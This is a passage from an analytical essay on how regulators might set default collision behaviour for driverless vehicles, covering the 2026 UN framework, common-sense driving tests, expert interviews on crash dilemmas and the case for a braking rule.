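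A UN forum adopted a newer international framework for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It sets common safety requirements and a shared method of validation (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One part of the framework, a draft UN regulation, went to the countries that are party to the underlying treaty on 30 July. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026), so it was still pending in December 2026.

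The framework relies on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Session reports on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe less emphasis on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley also quotes a provision on unavoidable collisions that is worded as an aim for the system rather than a fixed result, so authorities will need to interpret it. A guidance document on critical situations, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists for a November session, could help them interpret it consistently.

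This approach gives manufacturers room to develop better systems, which Paulo and Kirchmair also want. But one company could make a safety case for a car that almost never swerves, and another for a car that swerves whenever it estimates that swerving is the better option. Unless regulators agree on what the evidence must show, vehicles in the same jurisdiction could follow different rules in a crash, even under common procedures.

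### Testing common sense in ordinary traffic

Some researchers think regulators should pay much less attention to crash dilemmas. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, a 2020 article by Julian De Freitas and others, calls arguments about them "too contrived to be of practical use" and says these arguments should not inform engineering or policy.

As an alternative, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) propose in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* that regulators test automated vehicles for common sense. A driving test covers only a few situations, and we presume that a human who passes it has enough common sense to behave ethically in new ones. De Freitas and colleagues argue that we probably shouldn't presume the same of automated vehicles. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas Instilling Human Common Sense Aboard Autonomous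 Vehicles*, their standard is driving that is safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable.

A test of this kind could prevent many dilemmas. A car that needs 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h needs only about 4 from 30 km/h, so slowing down before a blind bend may matter more than any rule about whom to hit beyond the bend. Regulators can also observe how a car approaches thousands of bends, but will rarely see one in a real dilemma.

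Robinson and colleagues report that an independent expert group advising the European Commission in 2020 considered a vehicle's behaviour in a dilemma acceptable by default if the vehicle had followed the group's main ethical and legal principles throughout the events that led to the dilemma. This is a reasonable way to judge the manufacturer afterwards, but an engineer can't use it to decide what a careful car should do when a rock falls in front of it.

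The common-sense test has the same gap. Two cars could both be predictable, comfortable and safe in ordinary traffic, yet respond differently when they can't avoid a collision. The word "reasonable" might be used to choose between their responses, but people disagree about what is reasonable in those cases. The test is a good addition to a default and would reduce how often the default matters, but it can't replace one.

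### What the engineers think

The people who build and regulate these vehicles don't agree on a default either. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts, 24 in a Swiss group and 22 in an international one. Thirty-three had direct experience of developing automated vehicles, ten worked more generally in artificial intelligence or automation, and three worked for regulators.

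The experts considered two cases. In the first, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls in front of a car, which must either hit the boulder and kill the car's occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then varied the details, for example by adding people or changing their ages, to see what would change the experts' minds. Thirteen experts kept their opinions in both cases, eight changed them in both, and the others fell in between or gave no clear answer.

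| Consideration | Experts who relied on it |
|---|---|
| Saving more lives | 17 |
| Obeying the rules of the road | 10 |
| Who is responsible for the risk | 10 |
| The victims' character or value to society | 5 |
| Protecting the vehicle's occupants first | 3 |

Six more gave answers that the researchers classed as evasive. One of the six said the car "does not only have these two options" and should distribute risk according to several principles. That seems more like the objection De Freitas and his colleagues make, that the dilemma is unrealistic, than like evasion.

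Some experts favoured saving more lives for practical reasons. One argued that a car should steer towards a single person and give a group more space, because one person's movements are easier to predict. Others wanted cars to stay on the road even if more people died, partly because swerving could lead to something worse. In the boulder case, eight experts refused to let the car hit the pedestrian no matter how the interviewers changed the details, because the occupant had chosen to travel in the car and the pedestrian had not accepted that risk.

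These interviews were not a representative poll. Nearly all the experts worked in Western countries, and each faced different follow-up questions, so the numbers can't show which consideration matters most to experts in general. But they give a reason not to leave the default to engineers. Eight experts relied on character or on protecting occupants first, assuming none relied on both, and EU rules appear to exclude both considerations.

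### Whether braking is too thin a rule

Braking looks like a lowest-common-denominator rule, because hardly anyone objects to a car that brakes when someone is in its way, and the rule takes no position on age, sex or status. But it provides more guidance than a short list of unanimous principles, because it gives the vehicle something to do in almost every crash.

The car with the failed brakes is an exception. Under the EU regulation, a car with a fault must try to stop safely with whatever braking and steering it has left. If that isn't enough, and legislators have extended the default to mean "do not swerve", the car stays on course and kills the three elderly pedestrians. The rule settles the case, but the pedestrians' families get no reason for the deaths except that the pedestrians were in front of the car.

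The main argument against the braking rule is that it uses people's positions to settle a real moral conflict over whether saving more lives should outweigh the objection to sacrificing someone who was not in danger. In the example with five pedestrians, braking causes more than four times as many expected deaths as swerving, even after allowing for the hidden cyclist. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred to save more lives even when they could choose to ignore numbers (81.6%, after correcting the study's supplement, which printed the two figures in reverse). A government that always required braking would overrule them, and the lack of agreement would be a poor explanation for doing so.

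Defenders can reply that a default has to work with the vehicles that exist. Braking doesn't require a car to identify people or compare the value of their lives, and other road users can predict it. People can also accept braking as the default without agreeing on a moral theory. A utilitarian may think it causes the fewest deaths when estimates are poor, while a Kantian may approve because the car doesn't use one person to save others. If the 75-year-old woman asked why a car had hit her, the legislator could say that it would have braked the same way for anyone.

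This defence works best for a rule with exceptions like those in Regulation 157, under which a car brakes unless it has a clear path that is at least as safe. Such a rule wouldn't make a car hit a child when the next lane was empty. It ignores the personal characteristics that dominated the Moral Machine debate, which is an advantage because vehicles can't detect most of them reliably and the law often forbids using them. It also ignores the number of lives at stake, a real drawback that legislators can justify only while cars are bad at predicting what a swerve will do.

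Hölzer recommends braking as the default only until engineers can manage the uncertainty. If cars can one day reliably predict that a swerve will kill one person and save five, utilitarians will no longer have a reason to accept the default, but people who object to sacrificing an uninvolved person still will. Legislators would then have to choose between the two positions.
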